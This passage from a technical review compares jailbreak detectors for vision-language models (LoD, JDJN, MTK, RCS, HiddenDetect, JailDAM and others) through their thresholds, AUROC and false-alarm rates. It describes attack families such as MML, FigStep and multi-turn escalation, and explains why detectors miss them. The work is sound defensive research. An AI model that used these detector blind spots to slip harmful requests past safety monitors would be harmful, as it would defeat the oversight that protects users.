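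These F1 scores are about as high as the choice of threshold allows. A detector that caught all 400 attacks and flagged 40 of the 400 harmless inputs (10%) would have a precision of 400/440, or 0.909, and an F1 of 0.952. On most attacks, LoD therefore falls short of a perfect score because of false alarms, which the researchers accepted in advance.

One false alarm in ten harmless requests is a lot for an operator. F1 does not reflect this because half of the test inputs are attacks. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector would raise about 100 false alarms for every attack it caught, giving it a precision of about 1% and an F1 of about 0.02.

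Stricter thresholds lower LoD's F1 more than that of some competitors. The researchers recalculated F1 for thresholds from the 10th to the 99th percentile of harmless scores. LoD led at nearly all of them, but on Qwen2.5-VL, GradSafe was slightly ahead from the 95th percentile upwards. LoD should start to miss many MML attacks on this model at around that threshold, because about 6% of harmless inputs score higher than a typical MML attack. The highest percentiles are also hard to estimate from 100 inputs, because the 99th depends on the one or two most unusual questions.

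A more basic problem is that the researchers took the inputs for setting the threshold and the harmless test inputs from the same collection, so the false positive rate in the test was bound to be close to 10%, whatever collection they used. An operator whose users send other kinds of requests can't count on that rate, and the tests from October 2025 give an idea of how far off the threshold could be.

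### Why the October 2025 results were almost perfect

In the October version of the paper, LoD had an average AUROC of 0.9999 on each of the three models. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught at least 99.8% of each kind of attack, including all of the MML attacks, which it later missed entirely.

Both versions use the same method and the same numbers of training inputs. The main change was in the harmless test inputs. In October, Liang and colleagues used 400 inputs from SEED-Bench for their main results and reported results with MM-Vet-v2 in an appendix, where LoD's averages were already 0.980, 0.982 and 0.968. The January version used MM-Vet-v2 for the main results and added FC-Attack to the other five attacks. The researchers deserve credit for moving to the harder test, and its lower figures are the ones to rely on.

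SEED-Bench was so easy because its scores did not overlap with those of the MML attacks. On LLaVA, the highest SEED-Bench score was 0.238, and the lowest MML score was 0.443. MM-Vet-v2 inputs scored 11 times as high as SEED-Bench inputs on average, and some scored higher than any MML attack. SEED-Bench probably resembles the GQA questions used to train the autoencoder. MM-Vet-v2 requests are harmless too, but they require several skills at once and often longer answers, which makes them unusual to an autoencoder that has seen only GQA.

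The choice of harmless data also affected other detectors. JailGuard's average AUROC on LLaVA was 0.729 with SEED-Bench and 0.481 with MM-Vet-v2, which is consistent with its known weakness on open-ended requests. On Qwen2.5-VL, HiddenDetect instead scored higher with MM-Vet-v2 (0.816) than with SEED-Bench (0.676). AUROC depends on the harmless inputs as well as the detector, so AUROCs from papers that use different harmless sets are not comparable, even when the attacks are the same.

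In October, Liang and colleagues also changed the source of the threshold. They used the 90th percentile of scores on about 200 inputs from MOAT, another set of questions about images, which was 0.075 for LLaVA. This worked well on SEED-Bench, where LoD's F1 was 0.988. If LoD caught all the attacks, it wrongly flagged about 2.4% of harmless inputs, fewer than the 10% that the threshold allowed for.

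With MM-Vet-v2, the same threshold would have been a failure. The average harmless input from that collection scored 0.107, which is already above 0.075, so LoD would probably have flagged a large share of them. The mismatch exists on all three models:

| Model | Threshold from MOAT (October) | Average score of MM-Vet-v2 inputs (October) | Threshold from MM-Vet-v2 (January) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.075 | 0.107 | 0.253 |
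| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.071 | 0.106 | 0.335 |
| CogVLM | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.207 |

The January thresholds are three to five times as high as those from October, although both sets were chosen by the same procedure, which aims to flag one harmless input in ten. An operator who set the threshold using simple questions and then received more demanding ones would get far more false alarms than planned. In the opposite case, the threshold would be higher than necessary and the detector would miss some attacks. So although LoD can be trained without attack data, setting its threshold requires harmless data similar to what users send.

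### Comparison with an attack-trained version of GradSafe

The October tests also include GradSafe-Adapt, which Liang and colleagues trained on the labelled prompts of ToxicChat. With SEED-Bench as the harmless inputs, its AUROCs compare with those of the untrained GradSafe-Zero as follows:

| Model | Detector | MML | JOOD | HADES | VAJM | UMK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | GradSafe-Zero | 0.995 | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.987 | 0.966 | 0.953 |
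| Qwen2.5-VL | GradSafe-Adapt | 0.995 | 0.357 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.854 |
| CogVLM | GradSafe-Zero | 1.000 | 0.452 | 0.542 | 0.904 | 0.875 | 0.755 |
| CogVLM | GradSafe-Adapt | 0.996 | 0.544 | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.892 |

LoD scored above 0.999 in each of these cases. For LLaVA, the published figures for GradSafe-Adapt and GradSafe-Zero are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The percentage improvements listed for Qwen2.5-VL also match those calculated against GradSafe-Zero, so the whole comparison deserves some caution.

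Liang and colleagues take the results as a sign that training on known attacks generalises poorly. The JOOD result on Qwen2.5-VL supports this, since training lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.357. But on CogVLM, training improved detection of four of the five attacks, raising the AUROC for HADES from near chance to 0.984, even though none of the five was in the training data. ToxicChat contains no images, so GradSafe-Adapt had never learned from an attack that uses one. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how LoD would compare with a classifier trained on a broad collection of image-based jailbreaks and tested on methods left out of that collection.

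## First half of 2026: how well detection carries over to unseen attacks

Liang and colleagues trained LoD without jailbreaks because they expect a detector trained on known attacks to miss new ones. Two detectors from the first half of 2026 help test this. Gan and colleagues presented JDJN (Jailbreak Detection via JailNeurons) at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained it on one collection of jailbreaks and tested it on others. In June, Zhang and colleagues (not the JailGuard team) published MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics), which uses harmless inputs and plain harmful queries but no jailbreaks.

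### Classifiers that use a single layer

Before building JDJN, Gan and colleagues tried the simplest trained detector, a linear classifier on the hidden state at one layer. The models were LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, and the attacks came from JAMLLM (optimised pixels), FigStep (words drawn in an image) and JailBreakV-28K (mostly text jailbreaks with an image attached). At each layer they trained three classifiers, one per attack collection, always with MM-Vet as the harmless data. They then tested every classifier on all three attack collections and on three harmless sets: MM-Vet, multiple-choice questions about images, and ordinary text prompts.

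Nearly every classifier was close to 100% accurate on new examples from its training datasets. But no classifier trained on any layer of Janus-Pro stayed above 80% on all six test sets, and the other three models showed the same pattern. Two of the six sets contain unfamiliar harmless inputs, so a classifier's lowest score can reflect either false alarms or missed attacks. A linear boundary that separates one attack from one harmless set almost perfectly may therefore work badly on other attacks or harmless inputs.

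Gan and colleagues give two reasons. A full hidden state contains a lot of information unrelated to jailbreaks, and a classifier can pick up on it. Different attacks also affect different layers, so one layer is not enough.

### JDJN: neurons whose removal leads to a refusal

JDJN addresses both problems by selecting a few neurons from several layers. To find them, Gan and colleagues took jailbreaks that the model had answered and searched for the neurons they would have to switch off to make it refuse:

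1. At layer i, they multiply the hidden state o_i by a mask m, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. A value of 0 leaves the neuron alone and a value of 1 switches it off. The next layer receives

h = (1 − m) ⊙ o_i

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

2. They adjust the mask over 200 rounds to minimise

λ × Σ_j m_j + CE(f_i(m, x), "Sorry")

where f_i(m, x) is the model's output for the jailbreak x with the mask in place. The cross-entropy CE is lower the more probable it is that the answer starts with "Sorry". The sum penalises large mask values, so the search switches off as little as possible. The weight λ is 0.1.

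3. They keep the neurons whose mask value exceeds a cut-off τ, which is 0.4 for LLaVA. They repeat this at every fifth layer.

4. They join the values of all the remaining neurons into one list and train a linear support vector machine on it, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes.

Suppose a layer had only four neurons, with values (2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 3.0), and the search produced the mask (0.05, 0.90, 0.02, 0.10). The next layer would receive (1.90, −0.10, 0.49, 2.70), and JDJN would keep only the second neuron. In the real masks, fewer than 2% of neurons pass even a cut-off of 0.2, so for LLaVA the classifier uses fewer than 600 numbers instead of about 131,000.

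JDJN needs the mask only during training. To check a new input, it reads the selected neurons' values during the model's normal pass and gives them to the classifier.

The selected neurons affect refusals. In 500 successful attacks from JailBreakV-28K, switching off one layer's selected neurons raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to about 20% on Janus-Pro and 25% to 46% on LLaVA, depending on the layer. Switching off five times as many random neurons never raised it above 0.5%. The probability of "Sorry" stayed below 50%, although the model can also refuse in other words.

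### How far JDJN's training carries over

The table gives the percentage of attacks that JDJN caught at an FPR of at most 5%, with MM-Vet as the harmless training data:

| Model | Attacks used in training | JailBreakV-28K | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | JailBreakV-28K | 99.7 | 100 | 94.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FigStep | 73.2 | 100 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro | JailBreakV-28K | 99.6 | 100 | 85.3 |
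| Janus-Pro | FigStep | 83.8 | 100 | 77.6 |

JailBreakV-28K contains samples made with FigStep, so the 100% result on FigStep after training on JailBreakV-28K does not show detection of an unseen attack. Consistent with this overlap, 96% of the neurons that the search found for FigStep on LLaVA, and 98% on Janus-Pro, were also found for JailBreakV-28K.

JAMLLM is therefore the real test for the version trained on JailBreakV-28K, and 94.2% is a strong result. That version also scored 100% on Qwen2-VL and 94.5% on MiniGPT-4. Training on FigStep alone worked much worse. On LLaVA, that version caught 52% of JAMLLM attacks, fewer than four detectors that need no such training (CIDER at 77%, JailGuard at 71%, ECSO at 63% and GradSafe at 53%). This supports Liang and colleagues' concern about detectors trained on specific attacks, at least when the training data covers only one method.

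Gan and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety in JailBreakV-28K. They found some direct evidence that the neurons found for that dataset are relevant to JAMLLM. When they switched off LLaVA neurons that the search had found for JailBreakV-28K but not for JAMLLM, the probability of "Sorry" in response to JAMLLM attacks still rose to between 18% and 30%.

Variety may not be the only reason. Attacks that optimise pixels often state the harmful request openly in the text, as do many text jailbreaks in JailBreakV-28K, whereas FigStep's text is neutral. A detector trained only on FigStep may never have learned to recognise harmful text. In that case, training on plain harmful queries might have been enough to detect JAMLLM. VAJM also optimises pixels, and LoD, which learned from such queries, caught most VAJM attacks on three models even at an FPR of 1%. An attack that splits the request,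 such as MML, would be a harder test of JDJN, but Gan and colleagues did not include one.

The result on Janus-Pro also depends on the cut-off τ and the refusal word used to find neurons. Gan and colleagues chose τ = 0.2 for this model after comparing cut-offs on all six test sets, including the unseen attacks. With τ = 0.4, the value they use for LLaVA, JDJN would have caught only 62% of JAMLLM attacks instead of 85%. A developer could have found the better value without any JAMLLM examples, since 0.2 also gave the highest accuracy on harmless text prompts. Searching for neurons with "unfortunately" instead of "sorry" lowered the detection rate from 85% to 71%.

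The mask helps less in catching unseen attacks than the paper's emphasis on neurons suggests. When Gan and colleagues gave the classifier every neuron from the same LLaVA layers, it caught 87% of JAMLLM attacks. Adding the mask raised this to 94%, but it helped more by reducing false alarms on harmless text. Taking layers from all depths also mattered. Using only the first few layers worked much worse on LLaVA, and using only layers around the 20th, where HiddenDetect finds its strongest signal, worked much worse on Janus-Pro.

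### Broader training data and thresholds on a new model

*SALLIE* takes varied training data further, with about 20,000 malicious and 45,000 harmless examples. At each layer, the detector finds the training examples whose hidden states are most similar to the new input's and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of layers. The training data left out FigStep, which supplied the visual jailbreaks for the test. On images, including ones with planted instructions, the detector reached an F1 of 0.99 with Phi-3.5-Vision and raised no false alarms. But other training collections may also have contained images of words, so FigStep may have been a new dataset without being a new type of attack.

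The developers also checked which settings carry over to another model, Gemma-4-E2B. They reused the number of neighbours and the relative range of layers chosen on two other models, but took new reference examples from Gemma. When they also kept the old threshold, F1 was 0.68 on images and 0.62 on text. Resetting only the threshold raised F1 to 0.98 and 0.79. The detector's ranking of images evidently carried over well, but the threshold did not.

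### MTK: harmless neighbours, layer by layer

MTK also compares an input with stored examples at every layer, but none of the examples are jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues reason that a jailbreak starts from a harmful request, so in some layers its hidden state should be close to those of plain harmful queries. If the model is going to comply, the hidden state should move towards those of harmless inputs in later layers. The hidden state of an ordinary request should stay close to those of harmless inputs at every layer.

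For vision-language models, the reference set has 300 harmless and 300 plainly harmful inputs. Most of the harmless ones come from VQA, a collection of questions about photographs and drawn scenes, and 50 are harmless requests that look alarming. The harmful texts come from AdvBench, and Stable Diffusion generated a matching picture for each. MTK then works as follows:

1. It takes the new input's last-position hidden state at layer l and sorts all 600 references by their distance from it, nearest first.

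2. It finds the k nearest harmless references, with k = 10, and averages their places in the sorted list:

r_l = (1/k) × Σ_{j=1}^{k} place_l(j)

where place_l(j) is the place of the j-th nearest harmless reference.

3. It does this at every layer, which gives the sequence r = (r_1, r_2, …, r_L).

4. An isolation forest turns the sequence into an anomaly score s(r). This is a set of decision trees that split the data at random values, and an unusual sequence tends to end up on its own after only a few splits. Zhang and colleagues fit the forest to sequences from harmless inputs alone.

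5. MTK flags the input if s(r) > τ_β. For a target FPR of β, the threshold τ_β is the score that a share β of harmless inputs exceed.

If the ten nearest references are all harmless, their places are 1 to 10 and r_l is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If 40 harmful references are closer than any harmless one and the next ten are harmless, the places are 41 to 50 and r_l is 45.5. A harmless request might produce values between 5.5 and 8 at every layer, while a jailbreak's values might rise to 45.5 in the middle layers and fall back to 8 near the end. A detector that used only the last layers would get similar values for both.

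Ranks also discard the distances themselves. An input can be unusually far from every reference, for example because it contains an unfamiliar kind of picture, and still have a low r_l if the nearest references are harmless. This is useful because distance alone would make such an input look suspicious.

Like LoD, MTK uses plain harmful queries to define what harm looks like at each layer, then fits an anomaly detector to the results for harmless inputs. But LoD's classifiers learn a direction at each layer, while MTK only counts neighbours.

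### MTK's results on text and images

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK most thoroughly on text, with ten attack methods and four models. The average AUROC was 0.940 and the lowest of the 40 results was 0.835. HiddenDetect's averages on the same models ranged from 0.584 to 0.895. This is good evidence that a detector can work on many kinds of text jailbreak without being given examples of any of them.

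The tests on images are smaller. They cover two models and three attack collections, with MM-Vet as the harmless data. These are the AUROCs for MTK and two of the six other detectors:

| Model | Detector | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | MTK | 0.911 | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.940 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | HiddenDetect | 0.968 | 0.877 | 0.938 | 0.928 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | JailDAM | 0.612 | 0.671 | 0.598 | 0.627 |
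| Qwen-VL-Chat | MTK | 0.818 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.924 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | HiddenDetect | 0.774 | 0.980 | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | JailDAM | 0.519 | 0.634 | 0.627 | 0.593 |

MTK's lead over HiddenDetect is small on LLaVA, where HiddenDetect did better on MM-SafetyBench. However, HiddenDetect's developers chose its layers using examples in the formats of MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, so MTK achieved its scores with less information about the attacks.

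Unlike LoD, MTK might partly be detecting generated pictures, because all its harmful references have them and its harmless references from VQA do not. The results suggest that this is not what drives MTK's performance. With both models, MTK did better on FigStep, which contains only drawn words, than on MM-SafetyBench, which contains many generated pictures.

None of the three collections focuses on optimised pixels. Zhang and colleagues did not compare MTK with LoD. They report AUROC and precision for jailbreaks with images, but no TPRs. For one text attack, the TPR was 93% at an FPR of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. An operator who needs very few false alarms therefore can't assume that an AUROC of 0.94 on images means a high TPR.

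MTK is also fairly sensitive to its reference set, at least on text. On Llama-2, average AUROC over three attacks was 0.838 with 200 references of each kind, 0.938 with 800 and 0.906 with 1,600. Changing the source of the references gave values from 0.818 to 0.929. By comparison, replacing AdvBench with another list of harmful questions changed LoD's average AUROC by less than 0.015 on each of its three models. MTK's default of 800 was the best of the sizes tested against these jailbreaks, and if Zhang and colleagues chose it for that reason, they used some attack data to set up the detector.

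Zhang and colleagues found that attackers who know the detector can sharply lower the true positive rate of some detectors. Liang and colleagues did not test LoD against such attackers.

### Why published scores for HiddenDetect differ

HiddenDetect's average AUROC on LLaVA was 0.823 in Liang and colleagues' tests. In Gan and colleagues' tests, with an FPR of at most 5%, it caught only 33.5% of JailBreakV-28K attacks, 34.0% of JAMLLM attacks and 55.2% of FigStep attacks. The first result looks fairly good and the others look poor, but they do not necessarily conflict.

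Much of the difference could come from the measure used. Liang and colleagues isolate this effect by reporting both AUROC and TPR at an FPR of 1% for the same detector, model and inputs. HiddenDetect averaged an AUROC of 0.823 but a TPR of only 26.5%. Against FC-Attack, its AUROC was 0.910 and its TPR was zero.

A single TPR also says little about AUROC. TPR can only stay the same or rise as the permitted FPR rises, so if a detector has a TPR of t at an FPR of 5%, its AUROC must satisfy

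0.95 × t ≤ AUROC ≤ 0.95 + 0.05 × t

The lower limit applies to a detector that catches no attacks below an FPR of 5%, a share t at 5%, and no more until the FPR reaches 100%. The upper limit applies to one that catches t with no false alarms and all other attacks just above 5%. For HiddenDetect, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.97 given its 33.5% on JailBreakV-28K, and from 0.52 to 0.98 given its 55.2% on FigStep. Every AUROC that other teams have published for HiddenDetect on these two collections with LLaVA lies within these ranges.

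The choice of attacks also affects the average score. In Liang and colleagues' tests, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.327 on one attack, MML, and averaged 0.922 on the other five. *HiddenDetect* happens to report the same 0.922 average for its own tests on LLaVA.

Even for a single attack, the result can depend on which examples are tested. Liang and colleagues repeated the test with all 517 MM-Vet-v2 inputs and more than 2,300 MML attacks instead of 400 of each. HiddenDetect's AUROC for MML rose to 0.579 and its overall average to 0.868. With 400 inputs of each kind, chance would typically change an AUROC by only about 0.02, so the larger set probably contains a different mix of MML attacks. GradSafe's AUROC for FC-Attack on Qwen2.5-VL changed even more, from 0.959 to 0.604.

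Gan and colleagues also used a different model, LLaVA-1.5. HiddenDetect's developers chose layers 16 to 29 for LLaVA-1.6, and those layers may work less well on the older version.

Finally, Gan and colleagues tested only attacks that had succeeded. This should make detection harder for HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal, because attacks that the model refuses are likely to show those signs most clearly. The size of this effect has a limit. On LLaVA, 79.5% of JailBreakV-28K attacks succeeded, so the filter removed 20.5%. If HiddenDetect had caught every one of those, its TPR on all attempts would have been

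0.795 × 33.5% + 20.5% = 47.1%

The filter can therefore account for at most 14 percentage points on JailBreakV-28K. The limit is 6 points on JAMLLM and 4 on FigStep, where more than 90% of attacks succeeded.

### Conflicts that remain

Some results disagree even though the model, the measure and the source of the harmless inputs are the same. Three teams tested HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.6 with MM-Vet as the harmless data and reported these AUROCs:

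| Tests by | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HiddenDetect* | 0.997 | 0.846 | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.968 | 0.877 | 0.938 |
| Nian and colleagues | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.833 |

HiddenDetect's developers and Zhang and colleagues report similar scores on LLaVA, but not on Qwen-VL-Chat. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the developers report 0.910 for MM-SafetyBench and 0.764 for FigStep, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.774 and 0.980, which reverses the order of the two attacks. The teams may have used different samples from the collections, different layers or different prompt formats.

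The conflict over JailDAM is larger, and the choice of measure cannot explain it. Gan and colleagues found that JailDAM caught 91.3% of JailBreakV-28K attacks and 92.6% of FigStep attacks on LLaVA at an FPR of at most 5%. By the formula above, these rates imply AUROCs of at least 0.87 and 0.88, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0.598 and 0.671.

In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, JailDAM's results differ between the two protected models, by 0.093 on MM-SafetyBench. The choice of model should not matter, because JailDAM runs CLIP separately. CIDER also uses encoders that do not change with the protected model, and its results in the same tests are identical for both models. JailDAM may be less consistent because it replaces stored concepts while it runs, so its scores can depend on the inputs it has already processed and their order.

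## By July 2026: false alarms on harmless requests

JailDAM and LoD flag inputs that look unlike the harmless ones they were fitted to. In work presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Hua and colleagues object that harmless inputs can look unusual too. If a developer fits a detector to photographs of streets and kitchens, a doctor's question about an X-ray may score as high as an attack.

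### JailDAM on unfamiliar inputs

Hua and colleagues first repeated the test that Nian and colleagues had used for JailDAM, in which all the harmless inputs come from MM-Vet-v2. They took the hidden states of LLaVA's 16th layer for 414 of these inputs and scored each new input by its distance from them. This detector uses no attacks or list of harmful concepts, yet its AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM. A version that used embeddings from FLAVA, a separate image-and-text model, reached 0.977 without access to LLaVA. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on this test by learning to recognize inputs from MM-Vet-v2, even if it learns nothing about harm.

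They then added harmless inputs from other fields, including VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. JailDAM still caught 94.5% of the attacks, compared with 97.6% before, but its precision fell from 94.9% to 56.9%. Precision drops whenever a test contains more harmless inputs, so the drop in precision alone may overstate the problem. But AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of harmless inputs, also fell, from 0.913 to 0.706, so many of the new harmless inputs must have scored as high as attacks.

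### Contrastive scoring

The remedy that Hua and colleagues propose, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), compares each input with malicious examples as well as harmless ones. An input that is far from the harmless examples counts as suspicious only if it is closer to the malicious ones. RCS has three steps:

1. The developer chooses a layer, using pairs of requests that have almost the same wording but different intent. One pair asks how to snipe bargains on a shopping site and how to snipe a person there. The best layers are those where the hidden states of the two kinds are furthest apart relative to their spread. These were middle layers, around the 15th in LLaVA-1.6 and the 21st in Qwen2.5-VL.
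2. A small neural network shortens the last position's hidden state at that layer to a vector z of 256 numbers. Its training pulls inputs from the same dataset together, pushes different datasets apart, and moves the average harmless vector away from the average malicious one.
3. The detector subtracts the distance to the malicious examples from the distance to the harmless ones, and flags the input if the result is above a threshold.

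There are two versions of the last step. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) describes each dataset by its average μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. It measures distance in units of that spread:

D(z, μ, Σ) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The score uses the nearest dataset of each kind:

s = min D(z, harmless datasets) − min D(z, malicious datasets)

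Suppose z had only two numbers, x and y. One harmless dataset has its centre at (0, 0) and one malicious dataset at (8, 0). Both have a standard deviation of 2 in x and 1 in y, and the two numbers are uncorrelated. The distance to the harmless dataset is then √((x/2)² + y²), and the distance to the malicious one is √(((x − 8)/2)² + y²). With a threshold of 0, five invented inputs would give these results:

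| Input | Position | Distance to harmless | Distance to malicious | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | (2, 0) | 1 | 3 | −2 | Pass |
| Question about an X-ray | (0, 3) | 3 | 5 | −2 | Pass |
| Jailbreak similar to known ones | (6, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 | Flag |
| Jailbreak of a new kind | (0, −3) | 3 | 5 | −2 | Pass |
| Harmless question about a weapon | (5, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Flag |

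The X-ray question and the familiar jailbreak are equally far from the harmless dataset, so a detector built only from harmless inputs could not tell them apart. MCD can, because only the jailbreak is close to the malicious dataset. But MCD misses the new kind of jailbreak, which resembles neither dataset, and flags the harmless question about a weapon.

K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) makes no assumption about the shape of the datasets. It scales every vector to length 1 and compares the distances to the k-th nearest harmless and the k-th nearest malicious example:

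s = ‖z − z_harmless(k)‖ − ‖z − z_malicious(k)‖

Hua and colleagues use k = 50, so a few odd examples have little influence. In a small example with k = 2, the new input is (1, 0), the harmless examples are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the malicious ones are (0, −1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The second-nearest harmless example is 0.89 away and the second-nearest malicious one is 1.79 away, so the score is 0.89 − 1.79 = −0.90 and the input passes.

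### Fewer false alarms, but not few

For their main test, Hua and colleagues mixed text and image inputs from many collections, half harmless and half malicious. The table gives TPR and FPR in per cent, and for KCD and MCD it uses whichever of the three selected layers had the lowest FPR:

| Detector | LLaVA TPR | LLaVA FPR | LLaVA AUROC | Qwen2.5-VL TPR | Qwen2.5-VL FPR | Qwen2.5-VL AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
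| GradSafe | 96.9 | 64.9 | 0.754 | 85.1 | 44.7 | 0.720 |
| JailGuard | 86.0 | 35.3 | 0.778 | 64.1 | 51.9 | 0.440 |
| HiddenDetect | 79.9 | 16.8 | 0.901 | 85.4 | 37.3 | 0.799 |
| KCD | 94.1 | 10.1 | 0.977 | 96.1 | 17.8 | 0.963 |
| MCD | 97.2 | 15.2 | 0.986 | 98.2 | 24.2 | 0.981 |

KCD and MCD have by far the best AUROCs, but at the thresholds used here they flag between a tenth and a quarter of harmless inputs. Some of JailGuard's false alarms come from VizWiz, a collection of blind people's photographs and questions that is part of the test. JailGuard rotates the pictures, which can change the model's answer even when the question is harmless.

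JailDAM had a TPR of 70.6%, an FPR of 27.1% and an AUROC of 0.789 in this test. To isolate the effect of contrastive scoring, Hua and colleagues added a second autoencoder to JailDAM, trained it on malicious inputs, and used the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. AUROC rose to 0.915, which is good evidence for contrastive scoring because both versions use the same CLIP embeddings. At the chosen thresholds, however, the improvement came mostly from detecting more attacks, with TPR rising to 93.4% and FPR falling only to 24.4%.

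The FPR of RCS also depends on the random starting values used in training. Over 20 runs with different starting values, KCD's FPR on LLaVA averaged 10.1% with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points, and the best run had 1.7%. Hua and colleagues suspect that about 2,000 training examples are too few for a projection network with roughly a million parameters, and they expect more data to reduce the variation.

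They chose the threshold to balance accuracy and F1, not to reach a particular FPR. An operator could set a stricter threshold, and they argue that TPR would remain high even at an FPR below 1% because the AUROCs are close to 0.99. But a high AUROC does not guarantee a high TPR at such a low FPR, as LoD's failure on MML at an FPR of 1% showed.

### What contrastive scoring needs

RCS needs malicious examples, and in the main test these included jailbreaks. Hua and colleagues trained it on two attack families from JailBreakV-28K and tested it on a third, unseen family, but RCS still has attack-specific parameters, unlike LoD.

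An experiment with SafeMTData shows the risk of this dependence. In these attacks, a conversation starts with apparently harmless requests and becomes more harmful over several turns. KCD and MCD both failed to detect the attacks when their training included no such examples. After Hua and colleagues added five to ten, detection improved sharply and performance on the original data was maintained. A developer can therefore update RCS with a few examples once someone has found a new attack, but the first users of that attack may get through. An anomaly detector might have flagged those conversations because they were unusual.

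Malicious examples do not by themselves solve the problem of unfamiliar harmless inputs. Gan and colleagues trained JDJN, their classifier based on selected neurons, on jailbreaks from JailBreakV-28K and one of three harmless sets: MM-Vet, MM-Bench (multiple-choice questions about images) or text prompts. They then measured the FPR on all three, in per cent:

| Model | Harmless training data | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text prompts |
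|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | MM-Vet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MM-Bench | 16.8 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Text prompts | 28.5 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | MM-Vet | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | MM-Bench | 42.3 | 0.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | Text prompts | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | MM-Vet | 0.0 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | MM-Bench | 73.4 | 0.0 | 86.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Text prompts | 7.2 | 65.3 | 0.0 |

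Every version did perfectly or almost perfectly on the kind of harmless data it was trained on. A developer who tested only on that kind would have missed that the MiniGPT-4 version trained on MM-Bench flags 86.5% of ordinary text prompts. Gan and colleagues suggest that narrow training data lets the classifier rely on superficial differences. For example, MM-Bench questions allow only the answers A, B, C or D, so the classifier may learn to treat any open-ended request as an attack.

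JDJN's selection of neurons also reduces false alarms. When Gan and colleagues gave the LLaVA classifier all the neurons from the same layers, with MM-Vet as the harmless data, it flagged 44.2% of the text prompts instead of 1.9%. Other methods of selecting neurons gave even higher rates, 58% and 63%. The choice of features can therefore matter as much as the choice of harmless data.

### LoD on art, computing and mathematics

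LoD should be less exposed to this objection than a detector that knows only harmless inputs, because its layer classifiers also learn from plain harmful queries. Liang and colleagues tested it on harmless questions from MMMU, a collection of university-level problems with images. They chose art, computer science and mathematics, which have little in common with the everyday scenes in LoD's training data. The table gives average scores, together with the thresholds from the January 2026 test:

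| Model | Threshold | MM-Vet-v2 | Art | Computer science | Mathematics | Attack type with the lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.253 | 0.104 | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.335 | 0.105 | 0.062 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.382 |
| CogVLM | 0.207 | 0.079 | 0.033 | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.225 |

The unfamiliar questions scored about as low as those from MM-Vet-v2, and art questions scored even lower. This favours LoD, since JailDAM did badly on unfamiliar inputs. But Liang and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations, and an FPR depends on the highest scores. On LLaVA, the threshold is about 1.9 standard deviations above the average score for mathematics questions. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 3% of these questions would exceed the threshold. With a different distribution, the share could be as high as 22%.

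The result also depends on how the operator sets the threshold. On all three models, the average computer science and mathematics question would have scored above the lower thresholds from October 2025.

Liang and colleagues also describe a harmless request that LoD scored higher than an MML attack on LLaVA. The user shows a figure and asks for Python code to draw a similar one. The request isn't sensitive, but it combines reading a picture with programming, which is unusual compared with the training data.

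### Harmless questions on sensitive topics

Questions about art and mathematics are unfamiliar to LoD, but they are also far from anything harmful, so they don't test how LoD responds to a harmless question about drugs, weapons or crime. Such a question might shift its classifiers' outputs in the same direction as a plain harmful query. Zhang and colleagues, who developed MTK, call these requests pseudo-malicious prompts. Their examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. They rate LoD and JailDAM as not robust to these prompts in a comparison table, but the rating is only yes or no and doesn't include an FPR.

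Researchers originally developed tests of this kind to measure over-refusal by models. Two of them, XSTest and the much larger OR-Bench, contain harmless text prompts that resemble harmful ones. Gan and colleagues ran JDJN on both, using the version trained on JailBreakV-28K and MM-Vet. They also tested it on ordinary harmless data, including ScreenSpots and AndroidControl, two sets of tasks for models that operate software. The table gives the share of inputs flagged, in per cent:

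| Test set | LLaVA-1.5 | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MM-Bench | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary text prompts | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| ScreenSpots | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| AndroidControl | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| XSTest | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| OR-Bench | 39.0 | 28.0 |

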